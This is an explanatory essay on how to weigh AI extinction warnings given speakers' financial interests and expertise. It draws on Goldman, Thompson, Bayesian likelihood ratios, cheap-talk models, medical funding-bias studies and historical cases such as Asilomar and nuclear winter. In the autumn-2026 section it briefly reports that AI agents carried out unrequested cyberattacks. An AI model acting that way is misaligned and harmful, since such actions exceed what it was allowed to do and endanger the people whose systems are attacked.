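# Credibility and conflicts of interest in warnings of existential risk from technology

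## Who warns of extinction, and on what grounds could a listener believe them?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Since the 1940s, scientists, campaigners and company heads have warned that various technologies pose such a risk. In recent years the warnings have mostly been about artificial intelligence (AI). Other people with comparable qualifications have dismissed them. Most listeners cannot check the technical claims on either side, but they can look at who pays the speakers, what the speakers know about the technology, and whether their earlier predictions held up. These facts are less obviously evidence about the danger itself than either side usually assumes.

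The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave an early definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm must be permanent, so the definition excludes a world war with conventional weapons or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, since humanity could eventually recover from either. It also covers a future in which people survive but can never again achieve much.

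Bostrom also ranked the ways the world might end suddenly, roughly by how likely he thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, using self-copying machines the size of bacteria, came first. Nuclear war came second, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and a genetically engineered virus fifth, with particle accelerator accidents further down. The earliest man-made risk he identified was the first atomic bomb test, because some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts it because, in his view, a risk exists for the purpose of making decisions whenever people cannot rule out the outcome with the knowledge they have. Someone can therefore reasonably warn of a disaster that was never going to happen, and a listener who looks only at whether it happened will misjudge that person.

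### The people whose credibility is in dispute

Here, an advocate is anyone who publicly argues that work to reduce existential risk deserves more money, attention or legislation. A critic is anyone who publicly argues that the risk is overstated or that this work deserves less priority.

The most conspicuous advocates run frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all signed a warning of extinction. Some of their employees also warn of it, and others have kept warning after they left. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who sides with the advocates, mentions Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit research group, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded another.

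The best-known academics who warn of extinction are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for helping to invent deep learning, the method behind current AI. Less famous researchers worry too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company post. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Academia and industry overlap, though. Alexander offers Hinton as an expert with no tie to a big AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

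Non-profit groups do much of the campaigning and some of the research, and they depend on donors. Many of those donors, and many early employees of Anthropic, come from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Beatrice Nolan (2026) describes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* how the movement's adherents came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. She also reports that the advocates have fallen out with one another. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps run a group that sets safety benchmarks, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

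The critics also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own AI company, AMI Labs. He has "zero concerns" about extinction and thinks Amodei "deluded", according to Emily Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects forecasts of extinction by 2030 but holds that AI is already doing harm and that talk of the end of the world makes matters worse. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that such talk impresses investors, and the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) makes a similar case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in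 *The Big Whine*, grants that AI might conceivably lead to extinction, but thinks "How does this profit them?" is the first thing to ask about a warning from Altman, Amodei or Elon Musk.

On 30 May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies and prominent academics signed the same public warning of extinction, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group in San Francisco. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Kevin Roose, 2023) reported that day that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, along with Hinton, Bengio, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The Center's own *AI Extinction Statement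 Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed.

The organisers wanted to publicise how many serious people took the danger seriously, and the list of names is good evidence of that, but weak evidence of anything more specific. The statement gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen, so people who disagreed on all four could sign it. The list also shows how hard it is to sort speakers by interest. The Center for AI Safety lists Amodei and Hassabis under "AI Scientists", next to the professors, and Altman under "Other Notable Figures". Amodei and Hassabis are scientists, but they are also chief executives with companies to finance.

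In autumn 2026 the warnings turned into demands for action. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of more capable AI (recursive self-improvement) and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He mentioned in passing that critics accuse his company, Anthropic, of hype and of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month, accusing the AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and that the company's head of alignment science agreed with him. Anthropic went public in November. Legislators and voters now had to decide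 whether to act on warnings from people with a large financial stake in the outcome.

### What a conflict of interest is

In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, writing for doctors, defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest, such as money, is liable to distort judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is the purpose of a professional's work, such as the welfare of patients or the soundness of research. This meaning is more neutral and more useful than the everyday one, since people mostly use the phrase as an accusation. For someone who warns of extinction, or who dismisses the warning, the primary interest is telling the truth about the danger.

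Having a conflict of interest is therefore different from having acted on it. Thompson (2009) later restated this in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, insisting that the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone, and that pointing it out implies nothing about a person's motives. A judge whose brother is the defendant has a conflict before the trial begins and still has it after a fair verdict. Thompson looks at circumstances because outsiders can almost never establish motives, and the people concerned do not always know their own. Once money has swayed a decision, he thinks "conflict of interest" is too weak a term, and that negligence, misconduct or bribery may be the right word.

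Thompson's secondary interests include professional advancement, recognition, and loyalty to one's students and colleagues, as well as financial gain, and he considers most of them legitimate within limits. Rules focus on money because officials can measure it, but he says explicitly that money corrupts no more than the other interests do. By this standard, nearly everyone in the dispute has a conflict, including Amodei, LeCun, a campaigner whose salary depends on donors who fear AI, and a columnist with a reputation for debunking hype.

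If everyone has a conflict of interest, listeners deciding whom to believe need to consider how severe each conflict is. Thompson offers tests for this. Undue influence is more likely when the gain is large relative to normal earnings in the speaker's line of work, when the tie is long and close, and when the speaker has more freedom of judgement. The harm from such influence depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether independent people can check the decision. By most of these tests, a founder with a fortune in one company's shares has a severe conflict, whether the founder warns of extinction or dismisses the risk. An academic who once took a small grant has a much milder one. The fit with Thompson's original cases is imperfect, because a doctor's profession settles what the doctor's primary interest is, while a chief executive also owes something to shareholders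 and no professional body reviews an executive's claims about extinction.

### Five grounds for choosing between experts

A listener can examine more than a speaker's interests. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher of knowledge Alvin Goldman asks how someone can reasonably prefer one of two experts who contradict each other while remaining a novice. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions, whatever their reputation. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and had good eyesight. Marcus treats Coxon in much this way, as someone whose time inside OpenAI and Anthropic, about three years, qualifies them to testify to what people there think, but who also makes claims outside their expertise.

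Goldman lists five grounds a novice could use to decide which expert to believe: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. His conclusion about how much these help is "decidedly mixed".

Novices are weakest at judging experts' arguments. Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that people outside the field cannot tell whether they are true. The novice usually cannot tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion either, but can still use indirect evidence. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more, even without being able to assess the answers. Goldman accepts this as a fallible sign of expertise but warns that a fluent manner is a poor one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too.

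The agreement of other experts looks stronger, and the 2023 statement relied on it. Goldman shows with a little probability theory that it can be worth nothing. Let H be a hypothesis, for example that advanced AI could cause extinction. What an expert's belief in H is worth as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that belief is if H is true than if H is false:

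P(X believes H, given that H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, given that H is false)

When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the listener multiplies this by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose a listener gives H a 10% chance, and X is three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes H raises the listener's figure to 25%. If Y is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the figure rises to 50%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, as the disciple of a guru does, Y would agree with X whether or not H is true, so the figure stays at 25% however many disciples speak up. Even someone who echoes X only 40% of the time adds nothing, provided that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

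The number of signatures matters less than how the signers came to their views. Some may have worked through the problem themselves, or checked another person's reasons for flaws and found none. Goldman gives credit for both. Others may have picked the view up from colleagues, and their agreement counts for less. The same is true of critics who repeat one another. But a listener needs to know something about a field to tell who in it thinks independently.

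Credentials, the third ground, are another form of agreement. A university awards a degree when established experts are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they regard as basic. The degree is useful evidence when those experts are reliable, but if they share an error, it shows that the candidate has learned the error too.

Goldman mostly follows common sense on interests and biases. If a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in the other, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the other. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues that compared published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have pressed researchers for favourable results, or they may have paid mainly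 for studies of drugs that already looked good. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because then the novice has no unbiased expert for comparison. Researchers who compete for funds may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and those who study existential risk are as open to this suspicion as those in any other field.

Goldman considers a person's track record perhaps the best ground for believing them, because time can turn a claim that only experts can judge into one that anybody can check. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. A person who is repeatedly right, especially when there were thousands of possible answers and a lucky guess was unlikely, evidently knows something that others do not. A prediction of extinction cannot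 build a track record in this way, because if it comes true nobody will be left to credit the person who made it. Until then, critics can point out that extinction has not happened, and advocates can reply that it still might. Listeners can instead check the smaller predictions the same people have made about what the technology would be able to do, when, and what would go wrong.

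## When does a speaker's motive count against what the speaker says?

When an AI executive warns of a danger, Dean Baker first asks how the executive profits from the warning. Suppose the executive argues that a system able to improve itself would soon become too capable for people to supervise. The executive's profit doesn't determine whether the premises are true or whether the conclusion follows from them. But outsiders usually have to take some of the premises on the executive's word, such as what an unreleased model did in a test. They are then relying on testimony, which deserves less trust when the speaker has a reason to mislead.

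### When an appeal to bias is a fallacy

Logic textbooks call the mistake of answering an argument by pointing to the arguer's interests "circumstantial ad hominem". *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* (2006) recounts that textbooks usually list it beside plain abuse and the charge of hypocrisy, and reject all three as irrelevant to the merits of the opponent's position. The genetic fallacy is the broader mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. "AI companies profit from fear, so AI cannot be dangerous" commits both fallacies, as does "this critic invests in AI, so the danger must be real".

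Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* defines the circumstantial ad hominem as inferring, from someone's likely bias, that their belief "has not been proved (or is mistaken)". Bias alone never shows that a belief is mistaken, but it can show that nobody has yet given good grounds for the belief, if the only grounds offered were the biased person's word. The logician John Woods defends this weaker inference in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*. He thinks such a personal attack raises a doubt about whether the other party is arguing in good faith, and that the doubt is not a logical mistake as long as it stays provisional.

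Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, thought that whether it is fair to doubt an argument because of the speaker's motive depends on the kind of conversation. In a negotiation or a courtroom, everyone expects one-sided argument, so it is pointless to complain that a lawyer is arguing for a client. In an inquiry or a sincere debate, the parties should weigh the evidence on both sides fairly, and someone with a hidden stake may be bargaining while appearing to inquire. In one of Walton's examples, Wilma argues that reports of acid rain are exaggerated and that acting on them would cost too much, and Bob points out that she is the president of a coal company. Bob may fairly say that her argument needs a closer look, because she is more likely than a disinterested person to have left out evidence against it, but he may not conclude from her position that she is wrong.

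By Walton's standard, a legislator can fairly raise an AI executive's shareholding when the executive testifies about extinction, whether the testimony is alarming or reassuring. The legislator still has to examine the argument afterwards.

### What a listener gains by checking the argument

In the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest campaigners about the danger of AI, gives a reason to prefer examining the argument to judging the speaker. A listener called Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and judges it 90% probable, but he gives an equally surprising claim from a delinquent teenager only 10%. Arthur is right to treat them differently because he has only their word to go on. In another case, two people make surprising claims about physics. One gives detailed arguments and references while the other relies on leaps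 of faith, so Arthur can judge the arguments themselves.

Yudkowsky thinks authority and argument are not on a par. Someone who knows only that an expert believes a claim still has much to learn from the expert's reasons. Someone who fully understands the reasons has little left to learn from the expert's reputation, because the reputation was only ever a sign that good reasons probably existed. In the language of probability, the argument "screens off" the speaker:

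P(claim is true | argument and speaker) = P(claim is true | argument)

A proof's validity does not depend on who presents it. If a warning of existential risk is equivalent to a proof, neither the speaker's motives nor the speaker's credentials should affect whether readers accept it.

Listeners can disregard a speaker's motive only if they can check every step of the argument, and laypeople often can't because the argument rests on what Goldman calls esoteric premises. Even a listener who can follow each step may not know what has been left out. A motivated speaker can build a persuasive case entirely from true statements by omitting the experiments that went the other way, and a listener would need to know the field to notice. The speaker's motive therefore still matters somewhat until someone with different interests has also looked for the missing evidence.

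### How much a motive should move a listener

The likelihood ratio, which Goldman uses to weigh agreement between experts, can also measure the effect of a speaker's motive. In the example below, which uses fictitious numbers, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real and could hear from any of three equally well-informed speakers.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's probability after a warning | Listener's probability after no warning |
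|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2% |
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.02 | 69% | 6% |

For a neutral speaker, the probability that the danger is real and the speaker warns of it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that the danger is not real and the speaker warns anyway is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the danger is real after a warning is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%.

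The speaker who gains by warning is the most likely of the three to speak up about a real danger. That speaker's warning is weak evidence, because the speaker would probably have given it even if there were no danger, but it still raises the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 14%. A self-interested person's warning would be evidence of safety only if that person were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was one, and hardly anyone has such incentives. "They would say that anyway" is a reason to stay near one's initial estimate, which for a danger as large as extinction may already be high enough to justify doing something.

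Arguments about the motives of AI executives are mostly about which row the executives belong in. Baker, Marx and Serazio put them in the second, while Alexander's defence of the advocates puts many of them in the first or third. Critics need to be placed in a row too. If a critic runs an AI company that strict laws would hurt, the critic gains by dismissing the danger, and that reassurance should be discounted as much as a profitable warning. A speaker's row can also change with the claim, since an executive might gain by saying that AI will be immensely powerful and lose by saying that a court should halt its sale.

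A listener who thinks a speaker is equally likely to gain or lose by warning should average the chances of a warning in the two cases, not the two resulting probabilities of danger. The average chance of a warning is 0.65 if the danger is real and 0.31 if it is not, which gives a 19% probability that the danger is real. That is much closer to the 14% for a speaker who gains than to the 69% for one who loses, because people who gain by warning do it far more often, and any given warning has probably come from one of them. An advocate who wants full credit for speaking against interest therefore has to persuade listeners that they really do stand to lose by warning.

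### Why a long list of names can add little

If a second neutral expert independently gives the same warning, the listener's confidence in it rises from 47% to 88%, and a third expert raises it to 98%. Warnings from 350 signatories would put the matter beyond doubt if they were also independent. Most real groups fall somewhere between full independence and Goldman's example of a guru's disciples, who believe whatever he says. Even a modest chance that a group's warnings have a common cause limits how much their agreement can prove.

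Suppose that, if the danger were unreal, there would be a 10% chance that something would lead all the signers to warn together, such as an error in an influential paper they had all read. Then the chance of a unanimous false alarm cannot fall below 10%, however many people sign. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, which makes a warning from a thousand signers only slightly stronger evidence than a warning from one neutral expert. A listener who initially gave the danger a 10% probability cannot rationally go above 53%.

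A shared funder can skew which expert opinions people hear, even though each expert may be sincere. If a donor gives grants only to researchers who already worry about a danger, those researchers will have more time to publish, more students and more invitations to sign public statements. People will then hear from many worried experts but not from the unworried ones who left the field for lack of money. A company that hires economists who doubt the danger has the opposite effect. Open letters also distort the picture, because organisers publish the names of people who signed but rarely say how many declined.

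Agreement is more convincing when the people who agree have little in common. A shared employer cannot explain why a professor with no company shares and a chief executive who competes with other signers give the same warning, although the same book may have influenced them both. People with different employers and rival commercial interests signed the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, and this counts in the statement's favour.

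### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) showed that a rational decision-maker can sometimes do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one. Advice is useful only if it might change the decision. The decision-maker learns almost nothing when a biased adviser recommends what everyone expected, but an adviser who recommends the opposite must have seen something serious. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy. When an adviser who normally favours a policy opposes it, leaders learn of a danger that a neutral adviser could not have signalled so clearly.

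The fictitious speakers in the table illustrate this for a minister who will ban a technology only if the danger is more likely than not. The neutral expert can never change the minister's mind, because the probability of danger is 47% after a warning and 2% without one. The expert who loses by warning can change it, because that expert's warning brings the probability to 69%. The minister should therefore consult the expert with a stake in the technology and take a warning from that expert seriously. However, this expert warns in only about 6% of cases, and stays quiet in 60% of the cases in which the danger is real.

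A more cautious minister, who would restrict the technology at a 5% risk of disaster, needs a different adviser. The starting estimate of 10% is already above that threshold, so only reassurance could change the decision. If the expert who loses by warning stays silent, the estimate falls only to 6%, and the minister still restricts the technology. If the neutral expert, or even the expert who profits from alarm, sees nothing to warn about, the estimate falls below 3% and the minister need not restrict it. Most people would presumably set a low threshold for a danger as grave as extinction, so they should care a good deal about who reassures them and what that person stood to gain from alarm.

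Calvert also found that, in some reasonable circumstances, decision-makers should seek out advisers who share their own leanings, even when such advice is no cheaper than any other. From the outside, this looks like surrounding oneself with flatterers. This approach works only if the listener knows which way the adviser leans. Anyone who profits from a warning but appears to lose by it gains unearned trust, so both advocates and critics have a reason to dwell on what they have lost by holding their opinions.

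### How exaggeration makes warnings vague

The speakers in these examples choose only whether to warn, but real speakers also choose how grave to make a danger sound. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel built the standard economic model of a speaker who knows more than the listener, wants something slightly different and can say anything without direct penalty. Economists call such messages "cheap talk". *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of slides for a course on what managers tell investors, gives exact solutions to the simplest version of the model.

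Let m be the true size of a danger, between 0 and 1. The speaker knows m, while the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. The speaker sends a message and the listener chooses a response y, which might be how strictly to regulate. Their payoffs are

listener: −(y − m)²

speaker: −(y − (m + b))²

The listener wants a response that exactly fits the danger. The speaker also wants a bigger response to a bigger danger, but always wants it larger than the listener does by an amount b, the bias. Both know b.

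The listener can't recover the truth by subtracting the exaggeration, because the speaker will exaggerate more to compensate. If the listener subtracts 0.05 from whatever the speaker says, the speaker will add 0.10, and if the listener then subtracts 0.10, the speaker will add more. Precise statements lose their meaning, and, as Crawford and Sobel proved, only vague ones remain informative. The listener learns from them only that the danger lies within a certain range, and responds to the middle of that range.

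The ranges have to be of unequal length. A speaker whose danger falls exactly on the boundary between two of them must have no preference between the two messages, or the boundary would shift. The speaker leans towards the higher response, so the higher range has to be long enough for its midpoint to overshoot even what the speaker wants. The lecturer in MIT OpenCourseWare's 2025 game theory course works out by how much: each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length a, then N ranges have a total length of Na + 2N(N−1)b. That total must equal 1, and a must be greater than zero, so the number of distinguishable messages can be no more than the largest N for which

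2N(N−1)b < 1

For a bias of 0.05, three messages satisfy the condition (0.6 is less than 1) but four do not (1.2 is more). The speaker can in effect call the danger "small", "moderate" or "large", with boundaries near 0.13 and 0.47, and the listener responds with 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. "Small" covers about an eighth of the scale and "large" more than half. An exaggerator can therefore be fairly exact about small dangers but is vaguest about large ones, where a listener most needs detail.

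The speaker sometimes holds back. If the true danger is 0.45, the speaker would like a response of 0.50. Calling the danger "large" would produce a response of 0.73, which is further above 0.50 than the response to "moderate" is below it, so the speaker says "moderate". The three messages stay honest because the speaker fears setting off too strong a reaction. They are also quite informative, since by Jiang's formula they remove about four-fifths of the listener's expected squared error.

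When the bias reaches 0.25, no informative message is possible, and the listener does best to ignore whatever the speaker says and respond with 0.5. The pattern reverses for a speaker who plays dangers down. With the same small bias, that speaker's admission that a danger is grave covers only the top eighth of the scale. Their reassurance covers everything from 0 to 0.53, so an industry spokesman who calls a risk "manageable" tells the listener very little about its size.

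The model fits disputes about extinction imperfectly, because it assumes that the speaker wants only a little more than the listener does. An applicant who wants the job regardless of ability will call himself a good worker whatever the truth, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. Similarly, listeners would learn nothing about the size of a danger from a campaigner who wanted the strictest possible regulation at any level of danger. They might still learn from that campaigner which of two dangers was worse. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes a seller with two goods who wants only to make a sale and gains nothing from lying about which is better. If the buyer believes the seller's comparison, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and the buyer benefits too. By the same reasoning, listeners could trust a campaigner's ranking of engineered viruses against AI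 more than a separate warning about either, provided the campaigner does not earn more from one of them.

The assumption that everyone knows the bias is also doubtful here, because people disagree about which way the executives are biased. Jiang summarises a 2003 study by Morgan and Stocken in which investors cannot tell whether a stock analyst shares their interests or wants to push prices up. The analyst can then convey bad news credibly but not good news. Suspicion alone makes messages that fit the suspected motive less credible, even when the speaker is honest.

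Biased speakers are often the best informed, so ignoring them can mean losing useful information. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a like-minded adviser who knows less, a biased expert who knows more, or both. As the expert's bias grows, the leader may at first do best to dismiss the like-minded adviser, since that helps to keep the expert truthful. The leader should dismiss the expert only if the bias grows further. Legislators face a similar choice between independent academics and company researchers who have seen the newest AI models.

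### How large the bias is where people have measured it

Medicine offers the best measurements, because thousands of trials have tested comparable treatments with and without company money. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled 75 papers for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (Nejstgaard et al., 2020) covered expert advice, which is closer to testimony about extinction. The risk ratios below show how many times as often sponsored or conflicted documents favoured the product as other documents did.

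| What the reviewers counted | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and device studies with favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Drug and device studies with favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Favourable advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Favourable narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
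| Favourable opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |

The bias in sponsored studies is real but moderate, and Lundh and colleagues could not trace it to careless methods. Company studies were no worse at randomising patients or following them up, and were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83). The four estimates for expert advice are individually uncertain, but all are in the same direction, and the combined estimate is 1.26 (interval 1.09 to 1.44). Opinion pieces seem to show the largest effect, which would make sense because data constrain them least, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

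Some of the difference could arise because companies test different drugs from everyone else. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) addressed this by comparing psychiatric trials of exactly the same pairs of drugs. ScienceBlog reported that the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Much of the gap came from publication bias, the tendency for unfavourable trials to stay unpublished, which can make the published record misleading even if every published trial is accurate. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, also compares similar trials and gives a smaller preliminary estimate, that commercial funding exaggerated treatment effects by about 10%,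 measured in odds ratios.

Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* that the concept of funding bias should be abandoned because nobody has identified a clear mechanism. Leaving trials unpublished, as Oostrom describes, looks like at least one mechanism, but the objection is a fair reminder that company funding does not show any particular study to be wrong.

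The fictitious speaker who gains by warning does so 63% of the time, against 17% for the neutral speaker. That ratio of 3.7 reflects far more bias than is typical of sponsored studies, whose conclusions have a ratio of 1.34. If the speaker's ratio were 1.34 and the speaker still warned of 90% of real dangers, a warning would raise the listener's probability of danger from 10% to about 40%. With a ratio of 2.62, as for opinion pieces, it would rise to about 20%. People who dismiss a warning outright because the speaker profits from it are assuming a much stronger bias than researchers have usually found in medicine.

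Readers may be right to distrust an executive's opinion about extinction more than a sponsored drug trial, because a trial has a protocol, a control group and a regulator who can ask for the data, and the opinion has none of these. The medical figures also come from cases in which everyone knows the sponsor wants the product to look effective and safe. An AI executive who warns of extinction is claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful, as a sponsor would like, but also that it could be lethal, which no drug company wants to report. The medical evidence therefore supports some suspicion of the claim about power, but gives no comparable reason to distrust the admission of harm. It counts more directly against a company that calls its own product safe.

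## How did motive and expertise bear on earlier warnings about technology?

Warnings of technological catastrophe are much rarer than drug trials, so they have to be studied one at a time. The five cases below run from 1974 to the present. In each, scientists disagreed about a very large danger that laypeople could not assess, and people on at least one side had a lot at stake. Not all of the warnings were about extinction.

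### Recombinant DNA

The people who warned about recombinant DNA had helped to invent it. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University joined DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from other organisms. Colleagues worried about what would happen if a gut bacterium carrying such a hybrid escaped. In July 1974 Berg, James Watson and other leading biologists published an open letter asking everyone to suspend the most dangerous experiments until an international conference had assessed them. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these experiments included any that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that all of them observed the moratorium.

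Berg's group was holding up its own research just as it became promising, but it also stood to gain the chance to write the rules itself. Time counted 134 scientists, 18 reporters and only a handful of lawyers at the February 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that Nobel laureates argued on both sides and that technical questions dominated, while nobody discussed the people the technology would affect. He says the scientists began drawing up guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability.

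The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* notes that some people see the meeting as a success for self-regulation, some as needless alarm, and some as "self-promotion by a small but powerful interest group". A critique carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for more public control of biotechnology, argues that the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. That complaint is about who should have power over research, so it could be fair even if the hazard was real and the scientists were sincere about it.

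In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued binding rules for the scientists it funded, and later relaxed them. Bacteria carrying foreign genes came into routine use, including for making insulin, without causing the epidemics people had feared.

### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks predicted that fires started by a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke and block sunlight for months. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist at a Los Angeles research company, realised how cold this could make the planet. He worked out the consequences with Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack of NASA and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they published their results in *Science* in 1983. They understood atmospheres well, but the amount of cooling also depended on how much of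 a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and nobody knew much about either.

Sagan was the most famous scientist in America, and he took the warning to the public in a Sunday magazine. According to Smithsonian Magazine, this risked his popularity and his standing among scientists, some of whom resented the use of his fame for advocacy. But the theory also strengthened the case for nuclear disarmament, which Sagan favoured. A physicist who had debated him on television later called the theory "politics disguised as science" in an article for the Independent Institute, and accused Sagan's group of choosing a smoke layer that would produce the result they wanted.

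In 1991 the retreating Iraqi army set fire to about 700 Kuwaiti oil wells, which tested part of the nuclear winter theory. Sagan, Turco and Crutzen predicted effects well beyond the region. According to Discover (1992), they had assumed that 75 to 90% of the smoke from a nuclear war would stay in the air, because they believed that oily soot would not mix with water and so would not wash out in rain. Much of the soot from the Kuwaiti fires did wash out. According to Skeptoid, the separate plumes were also too small and scattered to carry smoke into the upper atmosphere. Temperatures fell around the Persian Gulf but not worldwide. One scientist complained to Discover that the qualifications drop out in brief interviews and "you get saddled with one prediction".

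*Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* names two groups that expected only a small global effect, the British Meteorological Office and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Livermore's lead researcher on the question thought the worst plausible cloud would resemble a bad day at Los Angeles airport. Livermore designs nuclear weapons, so it had an institutional reason to welcome doubts about nuclear winter. Its forecast was still a good one, and ignoring it because of that motive would have been a mistake. The Meteorological Office had no such stake, so its agreement was a reason to take Livermore seriously.

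The failed prediction is weak evidence about burning cities, because much larger fires could lift soot higher. Modern three-dimensional climate models still project years of ruinous cold if a full-scale war puts around 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Researchers now disagree mainly about whether that much soot would reach it. For a war between India and Pakistan, a group at Rutgers University has projected serious global cooling, while a 2018 study from Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause it.

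### Nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, an engineer who introduced the word "nanotechnology" in its modern sense, promoted the technology and warned about it. In a 1986 book, he imagined "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything by placing molecules precisely, and warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten all life on Earth. The warning reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company that did not sell nanotechnology, so he had little obvious to gain from the warning. But he was not a chemist and relied heavily on Drexler, so his agreement supported the warning less than his fame suggested.

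Drexler's best-qualified opponent was Richard Smalley, who had won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Baum (2003) printed four letters between the two men in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* and set out their interests. Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare society for such technologies. Smalley had spent a decade pressing for a national nanotechnology research programme and thought that talk of the technology's dangers threatened public support.

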